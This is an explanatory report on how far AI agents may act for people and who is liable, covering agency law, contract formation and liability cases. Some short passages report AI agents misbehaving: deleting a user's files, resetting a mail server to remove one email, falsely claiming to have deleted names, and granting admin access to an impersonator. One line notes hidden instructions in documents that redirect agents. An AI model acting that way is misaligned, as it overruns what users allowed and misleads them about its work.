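# How far AI agents may act for people, and who answers for what they do

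## What does it mean to give an AI agent authority to act for someone?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying goods, sending messages or changing files, with a person approving few or none of the individual steps. The word "agent" has two older meanings. Computer scientists use it for software that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Lawyers use it for a person who acts for somebody else, the principal, and who can change the principal's legal position by doing so. Examples include a manager who orders stock for a shop and a lawyer who settles a client's claim.

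Software has long acted for people. A standing order at a bank pays the rent every month, and this raises no legal puzzle because the customer fixed the payee, the amount and the date. With an AI agent, the customer sets a goal and the software decides how to reach it. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a user who asks for a two-week trip to Bora Bora with some beach time and, within an hour, finds the whole trip booked and paid for. The user picked none of the flights, hotels or cancellation terms. Giving an AI agent authority means deciding in advance which of these kinds of choices it may make, and the hard questions arise when it makes one the user did not foresee.

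### From instruction to action

Most current AI agents are built around a large language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in response to text or images. The model cannot buy a plane ticket by itself, so its developer connects it to ordinary software that offers it tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. When the user gives an instruction, the model makes a plan and writes a request to use one of the tools, for instance to open an airline's website. The software carries out the request and passes the result back to the model, which produces the next step. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the software stops for the user's approval.

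According to OpenAI's help pages, an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, works from screenshots of a browser window. The model gets a picture of the page, clicks a button or fills in a form, gets a new picture, and changes course if something has gone wrong. A less crude method is to use an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends another a fixed set of requests. An AI agent can click whatever a person could click on an ordinary web page, whereas the owner of an API decides which requests to accept. Desai and Riedl, a professor of business law and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, therefore see APIs as one of the main ways to keep AI agents within bounds.

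AI agents also commonly have memory, which lets them carry a user's preferences from one task to the next. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, an article for Stanford's CodeX centre, Stern and Greenwood call AI agents "transactional agents" if they make payments or enter contracts without a human reviewing each one. These agents raise the questions about contracts, but an AI agent that only edits files can still do a lot of damage.

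### What people now let AI agents do

In the autumn of 2026, two large companies released AI agents of this kind to the general public. Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, launched Muse in the United States on 8 September, and most of it is free. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an AI agent that takes a goal, makes a plan, opens a browser, fills out forms and negotiates for the user, and keeps working after the user closes the app.

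OpenAI launched its Dots later the same month, at first for individual subscribers who paid $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to its $20 plan and to users in Europe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and can take a standing assignment, such as watching an internet bill for price rises or checking listings for a flat within a budget. With the user's permission it fills in saved passwords, and in the United States it can go through an online checkout, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. A Dot can also start on a task the user never mentioned. In one example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, it finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund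 request once the user approves.

The clearest figures on the use of AI agents are for Meta's Muse. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. The article also reports that a quarter of them used it daily, that shopping was the most common use, and that the average purchase was more than $200. In the first week, Meta had to work with Stripe, its payment processor, to raise credit limits. Setting up an agent is not the same as relying on it, however. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which draws on internal data from the weeks after the launch, reports that just over 3 million people typed at least one request a week and over 4 million used Muse in some way.

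These people have handed over less authority than one might expect from the numbers. Muse stops for approval before it sends an email or completes a purchase, and Dots users also approve every purchase. Approving a purchase gives the agent authority for that purchase only. Standing authority is advance permission for a whole class of actions. At present, users give it mostly for smaller things, such as the "low-risk" tasks that Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* mentions Muse completing without sign-off. Users can easily go from approving single actions to giving standing authority, though. When ChatGPT is about to act through a connected app, OpenAI may offer the user an "Allow once" button, but the user can also save permissions for later, which are kept in the settings for each account.

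### Access, authority and responsibility

An AI agent's access is what its accounts, passwords and tools let it do, whether or not anyone intended it. Its authority is what its principal has said or implied it may do. Whoever is responsible answers for the result, by paying, putting things right or taking the blame.

The controls in these products partly reflect the difference between access and authority. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users choose which apps to connect and define what Dots may do on their own. Meta lets users decide whether Muse can only read their mail or can also send it. A read-only setting is more reliable than an instruction not to send anything, because an AI agent can misread the instruction but cannot send mail through a read-only connection.

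Without such a setting, an AI agent may do things that nobody wanted. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an AI agent access to her email and that it deleted files from her Mac. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that people install on their own computers. Giving it access to her email did not give it authority to delete the files.

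An AI agent can also have authority without access. A user can tell an agent to book a table, but the restaurant-booking service Resy has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, as Axios also reports. The user can authorize the agent to act for them, but can't give it permission to use Resy's system.

People and companies can be held responsible for things they never authorised. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. Desai and Riedl mention the case as a real-life version of software that sells at the wrong price. The chatbot only answered questions, so it was hardly an AI agent, but one that also issues tickets can put a company in the same position.

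An AI agent can also have all the access and authority it needs without being legally responsible for what it does. Software is not a legal entity, as Stern and Greenwood point out, so it cannot be held liable or be a party to a contract. If an agent buys the flight its user asked for, the user owes the fare. When something goes wrong, either a person or organisation covers the loss the agent caused, or the loss stays with whoever suffered it.

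### The people and companies involved

The developer builds the AI model or the agent product and releases it. The deployer is an organisation that uses an AI agent in its own business or service. The user is the person who gives the AI agent its task. A third party is anyone else the AI agent deals with or affects, such as a seller, the recipient of an email, or a stranger whose records it deletes.

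One company can fill more than one of these roles. Meta, for example, both builds Muse and runs it as a service. A person who runs OpenClaw at home, however, may have no deployer to complain to. Laws do not always use the same terms. In the European Union's AI Act, the closest term to "developer" is "provider", and a "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

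A single booking can involve all four parties. Suppose a travel company builds an app on another company's language model. A customer asks the app for a refundable hotel room under $200, and the AI agent books a non-refundable one for $260. The model may have misread the request, which would suggest that its developer is at fault. But the travel company could have added a simple price check and did not. The customer may have switched on a setting that lets the app exceed the budget, and the hotel may have put its cancellation terms where a screenshot would miss them. Each of the four had some influence over the booking, so each can blame the others.

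The user is not always the principal. Muse acts for its user, but Air Canada's chatbot acted for the airline that deployed it, not for the passenger using it. Both sides may soon have AI agents. Osmonbekov reports that Meta is working with partners including Shopify and Walmart on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for dealings between consumers' AI agents and those of businesses. A sale between two such agents would involve two principals and possibly two developers.

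### Legal agents and what they may do

The law has had detailed rules for centuries about people who act for others. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers, published the standard American summary, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, in 2006. American courts often follow it, although it is not a statute.

Its opening section defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, shows a wish for another person, the legal agent, to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the legal agent agrees to do so. All of these elements are necessary. An online shop that fills a customer's order does what the customer asked, but it sells on its own behalf, so it is not the customer's legal agent. A trustee who manages money for a child acts for the child's benefit but not under the child's control, so the trustee is not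 the child's legal agent either. Where the relationship exists, the legal agent gains power over the principal's legal affairs and in return owes the principal loyalty. Lawyers dispute whether software can fit this definition, because it requires both parties to be persons and both to agree.

The extent of a legal agent's power depends on the agent's authority. A bar with an owner and a manager can illustrate the main kinds of authority.

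Actual authority is what the principal has told the legal agent, expressly or by implication, that he or she may do. An owner who tells a manager to order whiskey gives express authority. Implied authority covers what the owner did not spell out. In an example from Stern and Greenwood, a manager in charge of the menu agrees to buy mocktail supplies in January. The manager has implied authority to do this if he or she could reasonably believe the owner wants it.

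Apparent authority protects outsiders, who cannot see the principal's instructions. It exists when something the principal said or did leads a third party to reasonably believe that the legal agent has authority. Suppose the owner introduces the manager to a distributor as the person who does all the buying, then privately tells her to spend no more than $1,000. If the distributor doesn't know about the limit and accepts an order for $3,000, the owner has to pay, but may have a claim against the manager for disobeying. The manager's own assurance that she was free to buy would not have been enough, because the distributor's belief must come from something the owner said or did.

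Ratification is approval after the fact. If the manager buys a $5,000 coffee machine without authority of any kind, and the owner learns all the facts and decides to keep it, the purchase binds the owner as if the manager had had permission from the start. Something close to this already happens with software. Desai and Riedl cite a chief executive who honoured the wrong prices that the company's AI tools had quoted to customers. A lawyer would call that ratification if a salesperson had made the mistake.

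### Who pays, and who is to blame

Agency law mostly determines whether a deal binds the principal. It offers less help to someone who never made a deal but whose files an AI agent has wiped. Claims for that kind of harm differ mainly in what the injured person has to prove.

Negligence is liability for harm that a person causes by failing to take reasonable care. A shopkeeper who leaves a spill on the floor all morning is liable to a customer who slips on it and breaks a leg, but one who mops every half hour may not be liable for the same injury.

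Under strict liability, care is no defence. The keeper of a tiger pays for the person it mauls, however good the cage was.

Vicarious liability is liability for somebody else's wrong. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist during a round, the driver's employer is liable too, even if it chose and trained the driver carefully. The claim requires the driver to have committed a wrong in the course of the job, so the doctrine is awkward to apply to software, which cannot commit a wrong in the legal sense.

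Product liability falls on the makers and sellers of defective products. Lawyers often describe it as strict because a buyer scalded by a kettle that left the factory with a badly fixed handle, for example, need not show that anyone was careless. But if the complaint is about the kettle's design or a missing warning, many American courts consider whether the maker's choices were reasonable, which brings the claim close to negligence. One accident can lead to several of these claims. If the van's brakes were faulty, the cyclist may have a case against the driver, the employer and the manufacturer.

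Someone can have to pay for a loss without being to blame for it. The careful employer pays for the driver's mistake but has done nothing wrong. Meta advertises that purchases made with Muse through Link, Stripe's checkout service, come with free cover for lost or damaged items, so a payment company may bear a loss that nobody would blame it for. It is also common to be to blame and owe no compensation, as when a driver texts at the wheel and by luck hits no one. Legislators and judges may make a blameless party pay for practical reasons, for instance because it profits from the activity or can insure against the loss. Blame depends more on what a person knew, intended or could have prevented.

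In a statement quoted by Engadget, Meta warns that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". A company that releases an AI agent with that warning takes a known risk, and so does a user who reads the warning and connects a payment card anyway. Either of them may have to pay for a mistake, whether or not they did anything wrong.

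## Is an AI agent a legal agent, a tool or something else?

Suppose the bar owner from the earlier example replaces her manager with an AI agent. She tells it to restock the whiskey for no more than $1,000. It orders $3,000 worth from a distributor and overwrites the distributor's stock records while logged in to its website. Whether the owner has to pay for all the whiskey, and who pays to restore the records, depends partly on how a court classifies the AI agent. Lawyers have variously argued that it is the owner's tool, that it is her legal agent even though it is not a person, and that it could be a person in its own right.

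### A tool in the owner's hands

The standard American answer is that an AI agent is a tool. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, only a person can be a principal or a legal agent. "Person" covers individuals, organisations, governments and any other entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. A comment on this rule reads: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes this as the apparent consensus, although a fair number of scholars dissent.

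DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, was the Restatement's Reporter, or lead drafter. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* (2006) compares a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. On this view, software such as an AI agent cannot be a legal agent, however skilled it is, because it is not a person. A child is a person, so a child can be a legal agent and can even bind an adult to a contract that would not bind the child.

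DeMott treats the user of a malfunctioning program like someone whose fax machine has gone wrong, even if the user did not anticipate the malfunction. The bar owner therefore cannot argue that the software went on a "frolic", the lawyers' word for an employee's departure from work for personal purposes, for which the employer is not liable. She is probably bound by the $3,000 whiskey order, as if she had typed the wrong number into the form herself, unless the contract rules on mistakes help her.

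People do not automatically pay for every accident that happens with their tools, so the owner may not have to pay for the overwritten records. To recover the loss, the distributor would have to show that the owner was careless, perhaps by giving the AI agent more access than it needed, or that the developer sold a defective product. If neither is true, the distributor bears the loss.

Critics of the tool view object that an AI agent, unlike a typewriter, chooses what to write. Kolt considers it outdated to describe AI systems as machines that simply respond to their programming. The Restatement's drafters explained that principals never have complete control because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands", and an AI agent is not such an automaton either. Kolt points out that the drafters wrote "at present", which leaves room for a different rule later, and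 that they cited only one article in support and none of the earlier work against them. Matthew Scherer, one of the dissenters Kolt quotes, argued in 2018 that agency law already allows for agents who are intelligent, use discretion and sometimes act against their instructions.

None of this shows that the owner should avoid paying the bill. She chose to use the AI agent and could have put a $1,000 cap on its card, whereas the distributor could not see her instructions. If an AI agent stopped counting as a tool whenever it behaved surprisingly, users of the least reliable agents would have the best defence. The tool view is weaker on the records, where it can leave an innocent distributor with a loss that resulted from how the bar chose to buy.

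### A legal agent that is not a person

In their book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), the philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White proposed instead that a sufficiently capable program can be its user's legal agent without being a person. They would apply the existing rules on human agents' authority to the program, in order to protect its user and the people it deals with rather than to give it rights.

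Roman slavery is the usual precedent. Roman law classed enslaved people as property, yet they often did business for their masters, and *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes who paid the debts. A master could let an enslaved man manage a fund called a *peculium*. A creditor could recover the whole debt from the master if the master had ordered the deal, but no more than the fund was worth if the deal was just part of managing it. If the bar owner gave her AI agent an account with $2,000 in it, then under the Roman rules she would owe the full price of anything she had told it to buy, but at most $2,000 for purchases it made on its own initiative.

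The comparison is only about legal technique. Enslaved Romans were people, and the law wronged them by treating them as property. Their case shows that someone who is not a legal person can still change another person's legal position. It is a weaker guide to software, because an enslaved man could understand a bargain and had reason to fear punishment.

If the AI agent counts as a legal agent, the owner's $1,000 limit matters because the order exceeded the agent's actual authority. She would owe $3,000 only if the agent had apparent authority, for instance because she had registered it on the distributor's website as her buyer without mentioning a limit.

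Calling the software a legal agent could make things worse for the owner over the records. If a court extended vicarious liability from employees to AI agents, she would have to pay for the records however careful she had been. So treating software as a legal agent rather than a tool can free its user from a bad deal, but it can also make that user pay for an accident.

Simon Chesterman, another scholar whom Kolt quotes, thinks agency law stops being useful just when AI systems act most independently. A principal is not liable for what an agent does outside its actual or apparent authority. If a human manager oversteps, the other party can at least sue the manager, but if an AI agent does, there may be nobody to sue. Kolt also mentions a possible compromise, drawn from Chopra and White, in which the case for applying agency law grows stronger as AI agents become more autonomous. If Chesterman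 is right, the problem with this compromise is that agency law deals worst with the mistakes of the most autonomous agents.

Supporters of the label could reply that a legislature need not adopt all of agency law, and could make users answer for whatever their AI agents do beyond their authority. That would close the gap, but it would also leave users with roughly the same responsibility as under the tool view. Shawn Bayern, a critic of the idea, argues that agency law needlessly complicates the response to unexpected behaviour by algorithms. Some of its rules would also be awkward to apply to AI agents. For example, a human agent normally may not pass work to a subagent unless the principal consents or there is an emergency, whereas AI agents routinely start other AI agents to do parts of a task.

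### A person in its own right

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and owe duties in its own name. A company is one, although it has no mind of its own. Lawrence Solum asked in 1992 whether an AI system could be one too, in what Kolt calls the seminal article on the subject. He tested the idea on an AI system that serves as a trustee and on one that claims constitutional rights.

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider giving highly advanced robots their own legal status as "electronic persons", responsible for any damage they caused. Mukherjee and Chang describe the reaction as hostile. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, called such a status "not appropriate" and warned of moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else bears the risk. In 2019 the European Commission's own expert group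 recommended leaving liability with people and organisations, and the Commission never adopted the Parliament's idea.

Some American states have already ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho's code has provided since 2022 that AI "shall not be granted personhood", and Utah adopted a similar ban in 2024.

Most supporters of personhood want something more modest than human rights for machines. Some treat legal personality as divisible, so a legislature could give an AI system only the capacity to own property and defend a lawsuit. Alicia Lai's 2021 proposal, which Mukherjee and Chang also describe, borrows from the limited company. The AI system would be the legal person and have to carry insurance, and its creators would be liable only for egregious conduct.

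The main difficulty with any such scheme is that an AI agent owns nothing unless somebody gives it something, so a judgment against it may be worthless. Insurance is the natural reply, and the example of companies gives it some support, since they also start with only what their owners put in. But suppose the law requires every AI person to carry $50,000 of cover, and the overwritten records cost the distributor $400,000. The insurer pays $50,000, and the distributor bears the other $350,000 unless it can also sue the bar owner or the developer.

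Lawmakers could raise the minimum cover to $400,000, but they could just as easily make the owner or the developer buy the same policy. The distributor would recover its money either way. Personhood adds a limit on what the people behind the AI agent have to pay. That limit might be worth having if the fear of unlimited claims kept useful AI agents off the market, but it would benefit developers and deployers at the expense of the people they harm.

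Deterrence is harder still. A fine can change how a company behaves because its shareholders lose money and its managers fear for their jobs, but an AI agent has no shareholders and no career. If the bar owner tops up the agent's account after every fine, she pays the fines herself. Otherwise, she can let it go bankrupt and start another.

Desai and Riedl therefore see personhood mainly as a liability shield, and point out that one company has already tried to use it. Air Canada suggested to the Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this. If a statute had made the chatbot a person, the passenger might have had a valid claim against a defendant with no money to pay it.

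Scholars disagree about whether Chopra and White support legal personality for AI agents. Desai and Riedl quote them as saying nothing would be gained by denying it to programs that "wield significant amounts of executive power". Mukherjee and Chang cite the same book as a warning against personhood. The quotation is about programs with far more power than a shopping agent like Muse, so Chopra and White can favour personhood for those programs without wanting it for Muse.

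A ban on AI personhood may also be easy to get around. Bayern showed in 2015 that existing American business law lets people set up a limited liability company that an algorithm controls in practice. The company is the legal person, so nobody has to grant that status to the algorithm.

### What economists call the principal-agent problem

Economists use the word "agent" more loosely than lawyers do, for anyone whose work somebody else depends on. Their principal-agent problem has three parts: hidden information, hidden action and diverging interests. The agent knows things the principal does not, as a job candidate knows more than the employer about his own competence. The principal also cannot see what the agent does after getting the job. These gaps matter mainly because the two usually want different things.

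Suppose the bar still has a human buyer on a fixed salary. Finding a cheaper supplier would save the bar $500 a month but take the buyer an evening's work, which he values at $100. He gains nothing from searching, and the owner cannot tell whether he has searched, so he doesn't do it. If she offers him a quarter of any saving, he earns $125 for work he values at $100, so he searches and the bar keeps $375. The $125 is part of what economists call agency costs, which include the losses from diverging interests and the expense of limiting those losses.

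Kolt argues that much of this problem recurs with AI agents. A user may not know in advance whether a general-purpose assistant can handle a specialised job, or afterwards whether it did the job well. But with AI agents, interests diverge more often because the user's stated goal leaves out other things the user cares about than because the agent is self-interested. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue anything like self-interest. In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Because profit is easier to measure than fair dealing, a system that aims at profit may get it through practices the user would never have approved.

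Employers manage such problems mainly through pay, monitoring and punishment, and Kolt doubts that any of these will work well on software. The buyer's bonus worked because he wanted the money, but Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey write that robots "don't necessarily care about money". Monitoring is difficult if an AI agent takes thousands of steps faster than anyone can read them, or takes steps that nobody would have thought to look for. It is also unclear how anyone could usefully fine an AI agent or damage its reputation.

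Kolt is convincing on pay and punishment but less so on monitoring. As Desai and Riedl note, software may be easier to monitor than people. The bar owner could not have followed her manager around all day, but she can log every request her AI agent sends and have another program search the log for orders above $1,000. Pay and punishment can also still influence the people behind an AI agent. A fine won't deter the agent, but it may persuade its developer to test the next version properly. Kolt reaches a similar conclusion and proposes more visibility into how AI agents operate and rules that divide liability among those who design, run and use them.

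### Borrowing from agency law without the label

Since 2025, much of the debate has been about whether agency law is useful for AI agents if they are not legal agents. Desai and Riedl think it is. In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), they argued that computer scientists had thought hard about making software follow incomplete instructions, but too little about loyalty and outsiders. Their 2026 article treats agency law as a list of harms to design against. They argue that software cannot consent to work for anyone and is not deterred by penalties, so imposing a human agent's duties on it makes little sense. But those duties, in their view, reflect centuries of experience of what goes wrong when people act for others.

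In one of their examples, a boss tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask questions. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. A court would ask afterwards whether the assistant reasonably believed the boss would accept this, and would probably find that the assistant did. A software designer can plan for such cases beforehand by making the AI agent ask first whenever the price is high and the instructions are vague.

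Desai and Riedl criticise Kolt for measuring AI agents against remedies designed for people, and for overlooking what engineers can already do. Both mishaps at the bar support their criticism, since a spending cap would have stopped the $3,000 order and the distributor could have given the AI agent a login that only let it place orders. Such controls work less well for harms that nobody anticipated. They also leave open who should pay when the owner did not set a cap and the distributor did not restrict the login. On that question, Desai and Riedl look to the companies behind AI agents and to product liability, which puts them fairly close to Kolt.

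Cheong, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, are more pessimistic. They argue that agency law fails to carry over to AI agents in three respects, the first of which is its structure. Agency law assumes a principal who instructs an agent, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer who built the product around it, and the user. Agency law can handle a human agent with several principals, but that agent's reasoning is his own. An AI agent's reasoning is shaped by the company that trains the model, and a stranger can sometimes redirect it by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads.

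The second failure concerns an agent's duties, which Cheong and colleagues group under loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. They draw on tests by Shapira and colleagues (2026), in which one AI agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. Another told a researcher that it had deleted certain names, but it had removed them only from its permanent memory file, and they were still in the text of the current session. A third gave administrator access to someone who had merely copied the owner's display name. AI agents are also poor at telling their principals what a job will cost. According to Bai and colleagues (2026), the amount of text a model processes can vary thirtyfold between attempts at the same coding task.

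These failings are serious, but they do not prove that AI agents fall outside agency law. Human agents also breach their duties, and agency law exists partly to deal with those breaches. Some of the failings may also shrink as models improve. A stronger objection is that the duty of care needs a standard. A court can ask what a competent broker would have done because brokers have licensing exams, professional codes and decades of malpractice cases. Nothing comparable exists for AI agents, and a high score on a software test does not establish what counts as careful conduct.

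The third failure Cheong and colleagues find is in enforcement. An AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, and with so many companies involved, it is hard to prove which one caused the harm. They doubt that courts could fill the gap by treating the AI agent as an employee. To decide whether an employee acted within the scope of the job, courts consider factors such as private motives and whether the mistake was foreseeable. Drunkenness, for example, can fall within the scope of a sailor's job but not a truck driver's. These tests are hard to apply to AI agents, which do not drink or run private errands. One could answer that an AI agent is therefore always at work, and that its deployer should pay for everything it does wrong. That rule is workable but much harsher than the one employers face.

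Mukherjee and Chang want courts to study the AI agent closely without treating it as a person or a legal agent. They imagine a user who asks for a report on market trends. The AI agent starts several others, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful, the developer sold a general-purpose product, and nobody can sue the software. Mukherjee and Chang propose a legal fiction, which is something a court treats as true because it is useful. The court would examine the AI agent as if it had intentions, foresight and a standard of care, and use the results as evidence about the people who built and used it.

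The court would judge intention by the goal the developers built in. Training a system to get around copyright protection is evidence that they wanted infringement. If they trained it to keep users engaged regardless of the consequences, they may have been reckless or negligent. The court would judge foresight by what the system predicted. Developers whose own logs showed a risk cannot easily claim that it was unforeseeable.

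For care, the court would look at which safeguards the developers left out. Mukherjee and Chang use a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which it is careless to omit a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. If a permission check costs $10,000 and prevents a 5 per cent chance of a $1 million loss, the expected loss is $50,000, and the developer should have added the check. The last step is to draw a graph of how each person, company and AI system contributed to the harm, so that the court can divide the blame.

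Company logs and design documents are ordinary evidence in product cases, so much of this would be familiar to judges. However, the test for foresight goes too far when Mukherjee and Chang apply it to training data. They argue that a developer who trains a model on documents about a risk cannot later claim ignorance of it. A large language model learns from much of the internet, which describes almost every risk, so their argument would make almost everything foreseeable. Mukherjee and Chang leave it to the courts to set the limits. The test for intention also has a gap, because if an AI agent pursues a goal that its developers never meant to give it, its behaviour is poor evidence of what they wanted.

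### What the label settles

The label determines whether anyone can sue the AI agent itself, whether the bar owner can rely on her private $1,000 limit, and whether she must pay for the damaged records even if she was not careless. It does not determine how she and the developer should share the cost, or how much care each of them owed. Calling the AI agent a legal agent also does not establish who its principal is, which matters when it works through a shop's own website and follows the shop's instructions as well as the customer's.

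Lawmakers can also assign liability without deciding whether an AI agent is a tool or a legal agent, just as the keeper of a tiger is liable for injuries it causes without a court having to classify the tiger. They can also use different labels for different purposes. Maritime law sometimes makes a ship itself liable, as DeMott notes, but agency law treats the same ship as an object that cannot appoint its own lawyer. A legislature could likewise treat an AI agent as a tool when it orders whiskey and as an employee when it damages someone's records. The bar owner would then pay for both and could try to recover money from the developer.

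## When is a person bound by what their AI agent agrees to?

A contract usually needs an offer, an acceptance and some sign that both sides meant to commit themselves. Courts judge that commitment by what a person's words and conduct would convey to a reasonable observer, so a buyer can't escape a deal by proving that she had private doubts. A buyer who uses an AI agent may not have thought about the deal, because she learns of the offer only after the software has accepted it. Around 2000, American legislators, with much simpler software in mind, established that a contract can form without a human reading it and that it normally binds the person who used the software. Most disputes will therefore be about whether that person can get out of the contract.

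### Contracts that no human has read

The main American rules are in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or to respond to electronic messages, without review or action by an individual. This definition covers both an online shop's order page and an AI agent that books hotels.

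Under the Act's rule on automated transactions, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. In the drafters' example, a carmaker's computer orders parts and a supplier's computer confirms the order and processes the shipment, each within limits set in advance. The drafters say the intention comes from programming and using the machine, so neither company needs to have intended this particular sale.

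A separate rule on attribution connects the order to the carmaker. An electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters regard an electronic agent as a tool, so they count what it does as the act of the person using it. A party can prove the connection with any evidence, including a password or other security procedure.

The drafters assumed that a program could do only what its programming allowed. But they expected that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they invited courts to interpret the definition accordingly. They did not explain whether that should make users more or less responsible.

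The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which also applies in New York, has a similar rule. A contract is not invalid solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, points out that this condition leaves courts room to decide when attribution is appropriate. Neither statute replaces ordinary contract law, which still determines whether there was an offer, what the terms were and whether a mistake undoes the deal. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* observes that the terms can be hard to establish because the buyer's agreement may be spread over her first instruction, her saved settings, the seller's checkout page and the payment.

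Courts were holding companies to their computers' output long before these statutes. In the Tenth Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), a Kansas driver had let his car insurance lapse in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for a new premium and told State Farm's local agent what had happened. The agent forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment. State Farm's computer then reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m., before the crash.

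State Farm argued that its computer had unavoidably reinstated the policy and that the company had not chosen to give up its right to refuse cover. The court disagreed. "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," the judge wrote, and the court held that the policy covered the accident.

That line suggests a broader ruling than the court made. By 6 October, a claims adjuster and two superintendents at State Farm had heard about the accident or the doubts over cover. The company still sent out the new policy on 10 October, and took over a month to tell the driver that it would not pay. The court could so hold that the company knew the facts and had waived its right to refuse. A user who first hears of a purchase when the confirmation arrives has a better argument against being bound than State Farm had.

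A company can also have to pay for what its software tells a customer, even if no contract contains the promise. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to compensate Jake Moffatt, who had relied on its chatbot when he booked two flights after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88, the difference between what he paid and the bereavement fare, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

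The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information on which they reasonably rely. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. It did not have to decide whether the chatbot had made a binding offer. That question could matter when a company has tested its AI agent thoroughly, because reasonable care is a defence to a negligence claim but does not release the company from a binding offer.

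### Mistakes that nobody was there to notice

Contract law lets people out of mistaken deals only in narrow circumstances. In an English case from 1939, sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant a price per piece. The court did not hold them to the offer because the buyer must have realised the mistake, as the trade sold skins by the piece. That result depended on what the buyer knew, but when two programs make a deal at night, there may be nobody on either side who could notice a mistake.

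The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in detail in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also posted most of the standing offers to buy and sell on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. The number of offers on its own exchange then gradually fell. On 19 April its software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might be unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

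That price came from B2C2, a trading company whose software was also running unattended. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had programmed in a price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when there was too little market data. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether in 13 trades for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

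Four of the five judges held that the trades were valid and that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them. In their view, the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. The judges also considered what B2C2 knew. Because nobody had reviewed the trades, they looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from the time of programming until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to exploit such mistakes. The trial judge had found that Boonen thought such trades unlikely and had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 against unexpected events.

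The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have undone the trades. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen's own reaction was good evidence of this, since he emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

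The majority's concern about certainty was reasonable, because the traders had chosen a system in which nobody would review individual deals, and none of them had bargained for a right to review them afterwards. However, the majority stated its rule for deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. AI agents built on language models are generally not deterministic, and their developers have not decided in advance how the agent should handle a particular deal.

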